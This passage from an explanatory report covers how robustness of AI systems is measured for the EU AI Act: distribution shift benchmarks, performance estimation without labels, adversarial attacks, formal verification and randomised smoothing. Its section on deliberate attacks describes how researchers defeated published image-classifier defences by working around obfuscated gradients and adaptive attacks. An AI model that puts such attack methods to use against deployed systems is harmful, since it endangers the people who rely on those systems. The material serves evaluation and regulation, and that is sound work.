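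Good measurements can still show when such a disagreement makes no practical difference. If one doctor thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 300 false alarms and another thinks 3,000, both should choose the low cut-off from the options in the table. But if a patients' group says 300 and a health ministry says 100, they want different cut-offs, and more testing can't resolve that disagreement.

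## How is robustness to ordinary change measured?

A detector that catches 90% of melanomas in a test will catch about 90% in use only if the patients, the cameras and the way doctors diagnose stay much the same. Conditions often change, for example when a clinic buys new lamps, a hospital abroad buys the software, or more young people start having their moles checked. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The AI Act's robustness duty covers such shifts unless an attacker causes them.

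### Stable in what respect, and against what?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a robustness test makes sense only after someone has decided which performance has to stay stable and against which changes. The first decision depends on which errors matter, just as the choice of metric does. A shop that mainly wants to catch shoplifters may tolerate a change that somewhat reduces its software's precision but not its recall.

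To show how much the second answer can vary, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on further images from that hospital and on a collection from the United States. Both teams compared AUROC before and after the change, but a hospital would learn little from either test about the problem the other team studied.

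The comparison covers the tests two research teams chose to run, not all the tests each system needs. A network that reads kidney slides, for example, will also receive slides from new scanners and laboratories. In the X-ray test, the Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, whereas the American ones showed features associated with it, so a fall in AUROC could come from the different patients or from the looser labels.

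In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) break a robustness claim into four parts. The target is what has to stay stable, the modifier is what changes, the domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. One of their examples is a model that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. A complete claim about it might be that its recall (target) falls by no more than three percentage points (tolerance) when the X-ray machine (modifier) is any of the five types that the region's hospitals own (domain). Freiesleben and Grote would set a tighter tolerance for a tool that supports doctors' decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

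If any of the four parts is missing, nobody can check the claim. Article 15(4) describes the domain only roughly and does not specify the other three.

### From one drop to the worst drop

The simplest measure compares a system's score on the old data, P, with its score on new data, Q:

Drop from P to Q = score on P − score on Q

A hospital usually wants protection against more than one change, so the tester states a set S of new conditions and looks for the worst:

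Worst drop over S = the largest drop from P to any Q in S

The system is robust over S if the worst drop is within the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote's definition similarly requires the target to stay within the tolerance for every change in the domain, but it counts rises as well as drops.

Suppose the melanoma detector has a recall of 90% at the hospital that helped develop it, and of 88%, 85% and 71% at three others. If S contains only the first two of these other hospitals, the worst drop is 5 points. If it contains all three, the worst drop is 19 points. Adding a condition to S can raise the worst drop but never lower it, so a provider that chooses S itself, as it does under the AI Act's internal control procedure, has a reason to keep S small. If robustness is measured by the average drop instead, the provider has a reason to add easy conditions.

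A loosely worded claim such as "robust to camera changes" can also cover very different results, depending on when the change happens. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by AI models, testers make changes either before a task starts or while the robot is working. One model succeeded in 6.3% of tasks when the camera change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the task. When testers changed the position of the object that receives the item, the model did better with the early change (56.7%) than with the late one (29.2%).

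A small drop in a score doesn't always mean that a system works well. A program that answers "benign" for every mole finds no cancers at any hospital, so its recall is always 0% and never drops. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests software that predicts the paths of moving objects, therefore reports two scores. Quality compares a model with a naive baseline on the shifted data. Stability compares it with the same kind of model trained without the shift. A regulator would need to set both a minimum score under the new conditions and a limit on the drop.

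### Artificial damage

The easiest way to create new conditions is to damage the test data on purpose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C. It was made with programs that apply 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The original labels still apply because the damage does not change what object is in the photograph.

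Fog is harder to see through than a change in brightness, so raw error rates for the two are difficult to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network:

Corruption error = model's error rates summed over the five severities / AlexNet's error rates summed in the same way

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7.

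ResNet-50 also made fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). A second version of the score first subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs, so that it measures only the decline. On this version, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on damaged photographs because they were better at classifying photographs in general. These results are old, but readers of a robustness score still need to know which version it is.

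ImageNet-C is easy to repeat, and every tester gets the same images. Its weakness is the choice of image corruptions. The mean gives snow and JPEG compression equal weight, which suits no particular product. Images from a skin camera used indoors will never contain snow, but some will contain hair, ruler marks or gel bubbles, none of which ImageNet-C includes. A developer could write a better list for skin cameras, but it would still omit any problems the developer hadn't anticipated.

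### Collecting the test set again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, limited the ImageNet photographs to a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

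Every model did worse. Statistical accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split such a fall into three parts:

Total gap = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the chance variation in which pictures are drawn, about one point either way with 10,000 pictures. The adaptivity gap arises when researchers tune their models to the old test set over many years. The newest models generally lost less than the oldest ones, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause, because they came after the most tuning. That leaves the distribution gap, meaning that the new pictures were slightly harder in a way nobody intended. Recht and colleagues got almost the original ImageNet scores when they used only the easiest pictures from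 their pool of candidates.

The models also kept nearly the same order, so a buyer who wanted only the best model could have relied on the old test. But Article 15(3) requires providers to declare a level of accuracy, and the models' accuracy levels changed. If careful researchers can try to reproduce a test exactly and still get scores that differ by 11 points, a declared accuracy of 91% describes one test set and gives only a rough idea of accuracy elsewhere.

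### Real shifts between hospitals, regions and groups

In the third method, the tester collects data from places where people would use the system. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten such datasets with experts from each field. The table gives the scores of ordinary models of the time on five of them. The rows use different metrics, so they are not comparable.

| Task | What changes | Without the shift | With the shift |
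|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing program code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

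The fourth row compares accuracy over all comments with accuracy in the worst group, where each group consists of the comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The comparison involves no new place or time, so a system can fail a robustness test on its original data if the stated set includes each group separately.

A model may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because of the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and dense wheat is harder to count, even for a model trained on local pictures. For the wheat and satellite figures, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model partly on data from the new places and tested both models on the same new pictures. For the tumour figures in the table, they compared slides from the old hospitals with slides from the new one, so some of the 23 points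 could reflect harder slides. Developers need to know the cause to fix the problem, but for patients at the new hospital the system is right 70% of the time whatever the cause.

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets in WILDS because scores on them fell sharply when the data shifted. They list others where the shift lowered scores only slightly, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations and rating Yelp reviews written by different users. WILDS shows that ordinary change can lower a score by 20 points, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

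They also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. Only the comment task improved much, from 56% to as much as 70% in the worst group. The models are now old, but robustness to one change still does not always carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstood artificial damage but not a change of dataset, and a method that made models more robust on a standard benchmark but less robust on satellite images. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) likewise concludes that no single method protects against every kind of shift. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that a tumour detector will work at a new hospital.

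### Tests that need no right answers

Metamorphic testing avoids the expense of labelling test data. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. For example, a tester can check a CV ranker without deciding whether an applicant is suitable. The score should stay the same when only the font changes, and it should not fall when a qualification that the job requires is added.

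Hendrycks and Dietterich built an early large test of this type, ImageNet-P. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example because the picture tilts a little further each time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes:

Flip probability = number of changed answers / number of steps

For noise, they compare each frame with the clean original instead.

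This method is attractive for systems that judge people, where the right answer is often disputed, but it measures consistency, not correctness. The program that always answers "benign" has a flip probability of zero. The tester must also be right about how each change should affect the answer. Rotating a picture of a mole shouldn't change the diagnosis, but making the mole darker might, since doctors look at colour.

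### Monitoring after release, and what unlabelled data can't show

No test before release can include every future change. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the AI Act therefore also requires providers to monitor performance in use. The difficulty, again, is getting labels. A hospital will biopsy many of the people the melanoma detector flags, so it can work out the detector's precision. It will rarely biopsy the people the detector clears, so missed cancers may not come to light for years, if at all. The provider does have a steady supply of new inputs, and can easily notice that these have changed. Can it work out from them how accurate the system still is?

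*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that labelled old data and unlabelled new data are not enough to determine a model's accuracy on the new data unless we also assume something about how the data changed. No method of estimating that accuracy can therefore work for every kind of shift.

A small invented case shows why. Suppose a simple detector flags tuberculosis whenever an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung. Last year a hospital X-rayed 300 people and confirmed every diagnosis. This year it X-rays another 300 and has no diagnoses yet, but it can see that 210 of the images show a shadow, up from 150. Two different events could explain the increase:

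| | Last year | This year, if there is an outbreak | This year, if the referrals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, tuberculosis | 90 | 180 | 126 |
| Shadow, no tuberculosis | 60 | 30 | 84 |
| No shadow, tuberculosis | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| No shadow, no tuberculosis | 140 | 70 | 84 |
| Images with a shadow | 150 | 210 | 210 |
| Statistical accuracy | 76.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% |

In the outbreak, twice as many people have tuberculosis, but a shadow still appears in 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Researchers call this label shift. In the other case, called covariate shift, local doctors have started to refer more people whose earlier scans showed a shadow. There are more shadows, but 60% of the people with one still have tuberculosis. The detector receives the same images in both cases, yet its accuracy rises by 6.7 points in the outbreak and falls by 6.7 points when referrals change. A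 third possible explanation is a faulty new machine. If it had put false shadows on 60 of last year's 150 clear images at random, we would again expect 210 shadows, but accuracy would be about 59%.

Importance weighting, a common estimation method, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Here each old image with a shadow would count 1.4 times and each image without one 0.6 times, which gives an estimate of 70%. This estimate is right if the referrals changed and wrong if there is an outbreak or a faulty machine. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), estimation methods commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has not changed, and researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In a real hospital, the patient population and the equipment may well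 change together.

The errors can be large even when researchers create the shift themselves. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods for estimating sensitivity and precision without new labels. In one test on artificially altered CIFAR-10 images, an uncorrected estimate based on the model's own top probabilities was wrong by about 40 points on average. The best methods were still wrong by 8.5 points. An alarm for changed inputs is useful because it prompts the provider to investigate, but an estimate with an error that large can't show whether a system still meets a minimum of, say, 88%.

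### Does accuracy on old data predict accuracy on new data?

A reasonable reply is that if models that do well on old data also reliably do well on new data, providers can concentrate on ordinary accuracy and worry less about robustness.

A model's accuracy on old data often closely predicts its accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of very different kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on old data against its accuracy on new data. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and 98% on satellite images. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the figure was 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for the others.

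Even if old and new accuracy fall perfectly on a line, a hospital can't predict a model's accuracy on its own patients without knowing which line applies. Each pair of datasets has its own line, usually well below the one where old and new accuracy are equal, and finding the line for a new hospital requires labelled cases from that hospital. Without them, a provider can infer only that its better model will probably still be the better one.

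Sometimes even that fails. On the tumour slides from WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals scored anywhere between about 50% (no better than a coin toss) and 95% at the new one. The differences remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) then found models for the same slides that gained accuracy at the new hospital as they lost it at the old ones.

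A likely explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which can score well by treating anything on grass as a cow. The more the model relies on the background, the better it does on similar pictures and the worse it does on a camel in a meadow.

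Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks show a neat line because the benchmarks are flawed, not because shortcuts are harmless. They work out mathematically which shifts expose a model's shortcuts, and show that the line disappears under those shifts. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the line, so they conclude that these datasets don't test for shortcuts. In the animal example, such a benchmark would contain new cows and new camels, with the cows still on grass. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on those datasets as proof of robustness. But the reply also depends on how often real hospitals or employers meet the damaging kind of shift, which the paper doesn't settle.

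In a second paper from 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the new data for groups of cases on which the models with the best scores on the old data did worst. In some benchmarks these groups made up more than half of the new data. A university news article about the work, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A search designed to find failures will tend to find some, so the size of these groups probably overstates the risk for a typical patient. But the pleura patients are a recognisable medical group, and a hospital that chose between these models by their average results alone would have bought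 one that did worse for those patients.

Newer systems show similar reversals. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one robot model succeeded in 97.8% of tasks under normal conditions and another in 93.3%, but when conditions changed during the task, the first fell to 70.1% and the second to 73.8%. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tested methods for training robust control software under 44 disturbances, and the methods' ranking depended on the task and the disturbance. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed for. For AI agents built on language models, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings of the same systems on different benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

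All these studies compare one test with another. To learn whether a test predicts performance in use, someone has to collect correctly labelled cases from where the system is used, and a fairly small sample can be enough. With 200 randomly chosen, correctly labelled X-rays, the tuberculosis hospital could measure accuracy to within about six percentage points, usually enough to tell 83% from 70%. It would need a new sample whenever conditions changed.

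## How is robustness to deliberate attack measured?

Good results under ordinary changes, such as a switch to a new X-ray machine, are weak evidence that a system can resist attack, because an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture it otherwise gets right. The AI Act puts such attacks under cybersecurity rather than robustness, but engineers again measure the worst drop in accuracy. For attacks, they look for the worst change to each picture separately.

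### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. It depends on how the system is used. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. For the CV ranker, a realistic attacker is an applicant who can't see inside the software, can edit only one CV and wants a higher rank.

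Robustness tests differ in how much the attacker knows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, study "white-box" attackers, who have full access to the network and any defence protecting it. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Testing against white-box attackers is the cautious choice, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once somebody leaks the design.

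**Allowed changes.** A digital colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually from 0 to 255. In the best-studied threat model for small pictures, the attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 and call it an L-infinity limit, because it applies to the largest change in any single number. The main alternative is an L2 limit, which applies to the straight-line distance between the two pictures:

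L2 distance = √(sum of the squared changes to all the numbers)

An L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For ImageNet photographs, Athalye and colleagues chose a wrong answer at random and tried to make the network give it, because confusing similar classes, such as a German shepherd and a Doberman, may not matter. Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error, so the same network looks more robust in this kind of test.

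### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define the usual score:

Robust accuracy = share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change

Testing every allowed change is infeasible. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit of 8, so the number of possible pictures has nearly 3,800 digits. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

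Testers can set upper and lower limits on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack then finds a harmful change for 30 of those 90. Robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a mathematical method proves that the network will classify 45 of the pictures correctly under any allowed change, robust accuracy is at least 45%. For the remaining 15 pictures, the attack found no harmful change and the method found no proof, so testers don't know whether a harmful change exists.

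Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound because, they argue, it is typically much closer to the truth. That is reasonable for comparing research models, but any error in an upper bound favours the provider. A provider that tests its own product with weak attacks gets a better score than one that uses strong attacks.

### How published defences failed

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows for each number in the picture whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. The attacker moves every number slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings back any that have moved further than the attack allows, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. A defence can therefore defeat the attack either by making the network more robust or merely by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient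 or by changing the input at random.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on useless gradients. The researchers worked around this, for example by substituting a similar step that does have a gradient, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The accuracy of those six under attack fell to between 0% and 9%, although some of these figures exclude extra training that the inventors had also proposed.

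The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples and train the network until it classifies them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to invalidate its inventors' claims.

They also list symptoms of a useless gradient that an auditor could check for fairly easily. Something is wrong with the test if black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, if random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed, or if the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes.

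After this, researchers tested their defences more seriously. The share of new defences whose inventors had tried "adaptive" attacks, meaning attacks designed against that particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether better testing had produced better defences, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its inventors had reported, and most added no robustness. Almost every inventor had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack built to beat an earlier defence.

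Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general, but it is a serious warning about self-assessment. The defences had passed review at top conferences, and their inventors knew them better than anyone else. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the inventors had tried, and used well-known tools. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

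*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that deployed multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, still have no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Many reported defences for language models have also failed under adaptive testing.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every laboratory designs its own attack, nobody can compare the scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, three that use the gradient and one that uses only the network's outputs, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. The tester has no settings to adjust, which removes one way of producing a weak attack by accident or on purpose.

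Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. One network's raw scores were so large that the computer rounded almost the whole gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by the same constant changes none of the network's answers, but it made a standard attack far more effective, so the apparent robustness came largely from rounding.

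RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues set up, applies AutoAttack to every entry under fixed limits. It excludes networks that have useless gradients, behave randomly, or run a search while they classify, because no standard test is reliable for them. It also flags models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated, and records a lower score if an outside attack achieves one. A fixed test gives comparable results for the designs it suits, but other designs still need a specialist to test them. Croce and Hein themselves offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

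In March 2021, the best entry for CIFAR-10 pictures under the 8/255 limit had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 RobustBench models, with CIFAR-10 entries up to 2024, and the best CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28%. That model still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can make changes of up to about 3% of the colour scale, including pictures it gets wrong without an attack. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, since 75.28% is an upper bound.

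### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Defended networks usually make more mistakes than undefended ones when nobody is attacking them. Papers on defences rarely show how many more, because they leave out an undefended network's score. Bunzel added this comparison. The last column gives the average difference in ordinary accuracy from an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

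| Pictures | Limit on the attacker | Average accuracy, no attack | Average robust accuracy | Difference from undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody had published a score for the exact design. The loss remains when only exact matches are counted, with averages ranging from 4 to 14 points.

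Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. Suppose the undefended model fails on every attacked picture and the robust one gets 75.28% of them right. The undefended model then makes fewer mistakes overall unless attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. All mistakes count equally in this calculation, but attackers choose the cases where a mistake helps them most. A car maker might still prefer the robust model if only one picture in a thousand were altered but that picture could cause a crash.

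The AI Act requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and cybersecurity, so a provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up for security.

### Proofs about whole networks

Formal verification tools try to prove that no allowed change can alter an answer. Many start with the range of values that each number in the picture could take and use it to calculate a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is still above the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete. The calculated ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation does not fully account for how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, a crude calculation puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. When the ranges are too wide to complete the proof, the tool splits the problem into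 smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each, which can take a very long time.

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the stated property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming agent, so good verification software may be getting easier to make.

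The 94% covers only the competition's test cases, so it doesn't mean that engineers can verify 94% of the networks in use. The competing teams vote on which sets of cases go into the main track, and almost a third of the cases concern tiny text classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 units. Other sets are deliberately hard, because their designers removed the easy cases. The total also can't show progress over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner settled 2,575 cases, but from a smaller collection.

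Verification tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, Vibecheck gave none, and an unfinished tool with a late bug gave 955. For most cases the organisers don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding can also affect the results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that fooled a network on one computer but not on another. The 2026 organisers therefore used a single software version for checking, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how the network will behave on a customer's machine.

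Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to verify. Three of them, all for CIFAR-10, show the range in how close proofs come to the true robust accuracy. The verifier α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 pictures.

| Limit | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Proved robust | Undecided | True robust accuracy lies between |
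|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% and 72.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% and 74.6% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% and 36.8% |

The true figure in the last row is known to within 1.3 points, which is unusually precise, but the network is wrong on 43% of unaltered pictures. The best RobustBench model scores about twice as high under the same limit, though its score is only an upper bound. At present, a buyer who wants proven robustness has to accept a much lower score than that of the best unproven models, whose scores a future attack may disprove.

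Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs. One set of cases in the competition concerns experimental networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a tool can check a rule over whole ranges of flight conditions instead of tiny changes to one example. The proof can then cover the situations engineers worry about.

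### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, so it also works for networks that are too large for exact verification. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in each copy. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.
2. Run the network on all the copies.
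3. Give the most common answer as the system's answer.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate a radius R. No change with an L2 distance below R can alter the answer.

pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33.

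Suppose an attacker changes the picture by a distance d. If d is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like those of the original, and the vote can't shift far. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by d/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by d/σ. The majority answer stays ahead until the two meet, which gives the formula that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

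With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

Testers have to estimate pA from a sample. By the rule of three, about 300 noisy copies that all get the same answer are enough for 95% confidence that pA is above 0.99. Raising that bound to 0.999 takes about 3,000 copies and increases the radius only to 1.55. Stronger noise increases the radius more quickly but hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes. The guarantee applies only to the complete voting system, so it is lost if a provider certifies that system but sells the network alone to avoid running it hundreds of times per picture.

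A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, can illustrate a distance of 1.16. The photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1.

| Change to the photograph | L2 distance | Within 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the numbers move by one step out of 255 | 1.08 | Yes |
| All of the numbers move by one step out of 255 | 1.52 | No |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.73 | No |
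| An edge 100 pixels tall, between areas half the brightness scale apart, moves sideways by one pixel | 8.7 | No |
| A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels changes every number under it by half the scale | 17.3 | No |

The sticker covers less than 1% of the photograph, but it changes the image by about fifteen times the certified radius. Moving the camera slightly also takes the image far outside the radius, because it shifts many edges at once. "No" in the table means only that the guarantee doesn't apply. The network might or might not read the road sign correctly with the sticker on it.

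The meaning of a radius also depends on the size of the picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture, with only 3,072 numbers, a distance of 1.16 allows every number to move by five steps. A certificate that gives a radius is therefore incomplete without the picture size and the scale of the numbers, just as a precision figure is incomplete without how common the disease is.

Researchers have tried to certify robustness to real camera movements directly. One set of cases in the 2026 competition tests whether a network still recognises an object when an indoor camera moves. The movements tested are typically a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot's camera would move in practice.

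### What a regulator could write from this

If a rule required road-sign software to keep 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, an authority could enforce it, because two laboratories testing the same network on the same pictures would get nearly the same result. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers choose such limits so that the correct answer stays the same within them, and robustness to these small changes is "necessary but not sufficient". The limit isn't based on studies of people who attack road signs, and a vandal with a sticker doesn't have to keep within it. Developers could also tune their defences to AutoAttack's four known attacks, a risk that led Croce and colleagues to invite outside attacks on the models in their ranking.

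If the rule demanded proofs instead, a later attack couldn't overturn the result. But few image classifiers could meet the threshold unless it were low, and the proof would still cover the wrong kind of change. For CVs, it isn't even clear what counts as a small distance. The competition's text cases represent each sentence as 30 numbers and define a box that contains the results for a set of paraphrases. A tool can prove that every point in the box gets the same label, but another paraphrase may lie outside it.

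The AI Act requires systems to be "resilient" against attempts to exploit their weaknesses, which covers stickers, hidden text and attacks not yet invented. An authority can show that a system breaks this rule by finding one attack that works, but no test can show that a system obeys it because, as Athalye and colleagues put it, a defender "must show no attack can succeed".

A rule could also describe the threat in physical terms, such as stickers covering up to 5% of a sign, seen from 5 to 50 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to the side. That is much closer to what a car maker should worry about, and testers can try it. The result is again only an upper bound, and it depends on the testers' skill and time, since a good adaptive attack has to be designed for the specific system. The rule would therefore need to fix the level of skill and the time allowed too. Even then, a product that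 passes this year could fail next year, unchanged, because somebody has found a better attack.

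## In which fields do tests already support numerical rules?

Some rules already contain numbers. An EU decision on border control limits how often face recognition software may fail to recognise a genuine traveller. Aircraft makers design for catastrophic failures to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Five questions help to compare face recognition, medical devices, road vehicles and aviation: whether there is a ground truth, whether testers agree on a metric, whether someone other than the maker runs the tests, whether there is evidence that a good score means good performance in use, and whether a rule sets a number.

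Article 15 of the AI Act applies to only some of these fields. It covers medical devices that need an outside assessment and software that identifies people in a crowd. It doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those laws.

### Face recognition

In its simplest form, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It turns each face into a list of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match. Two error rates follow:

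False match rate = share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold

False non-match rate = share of comparisons between photographs of one person that score below it

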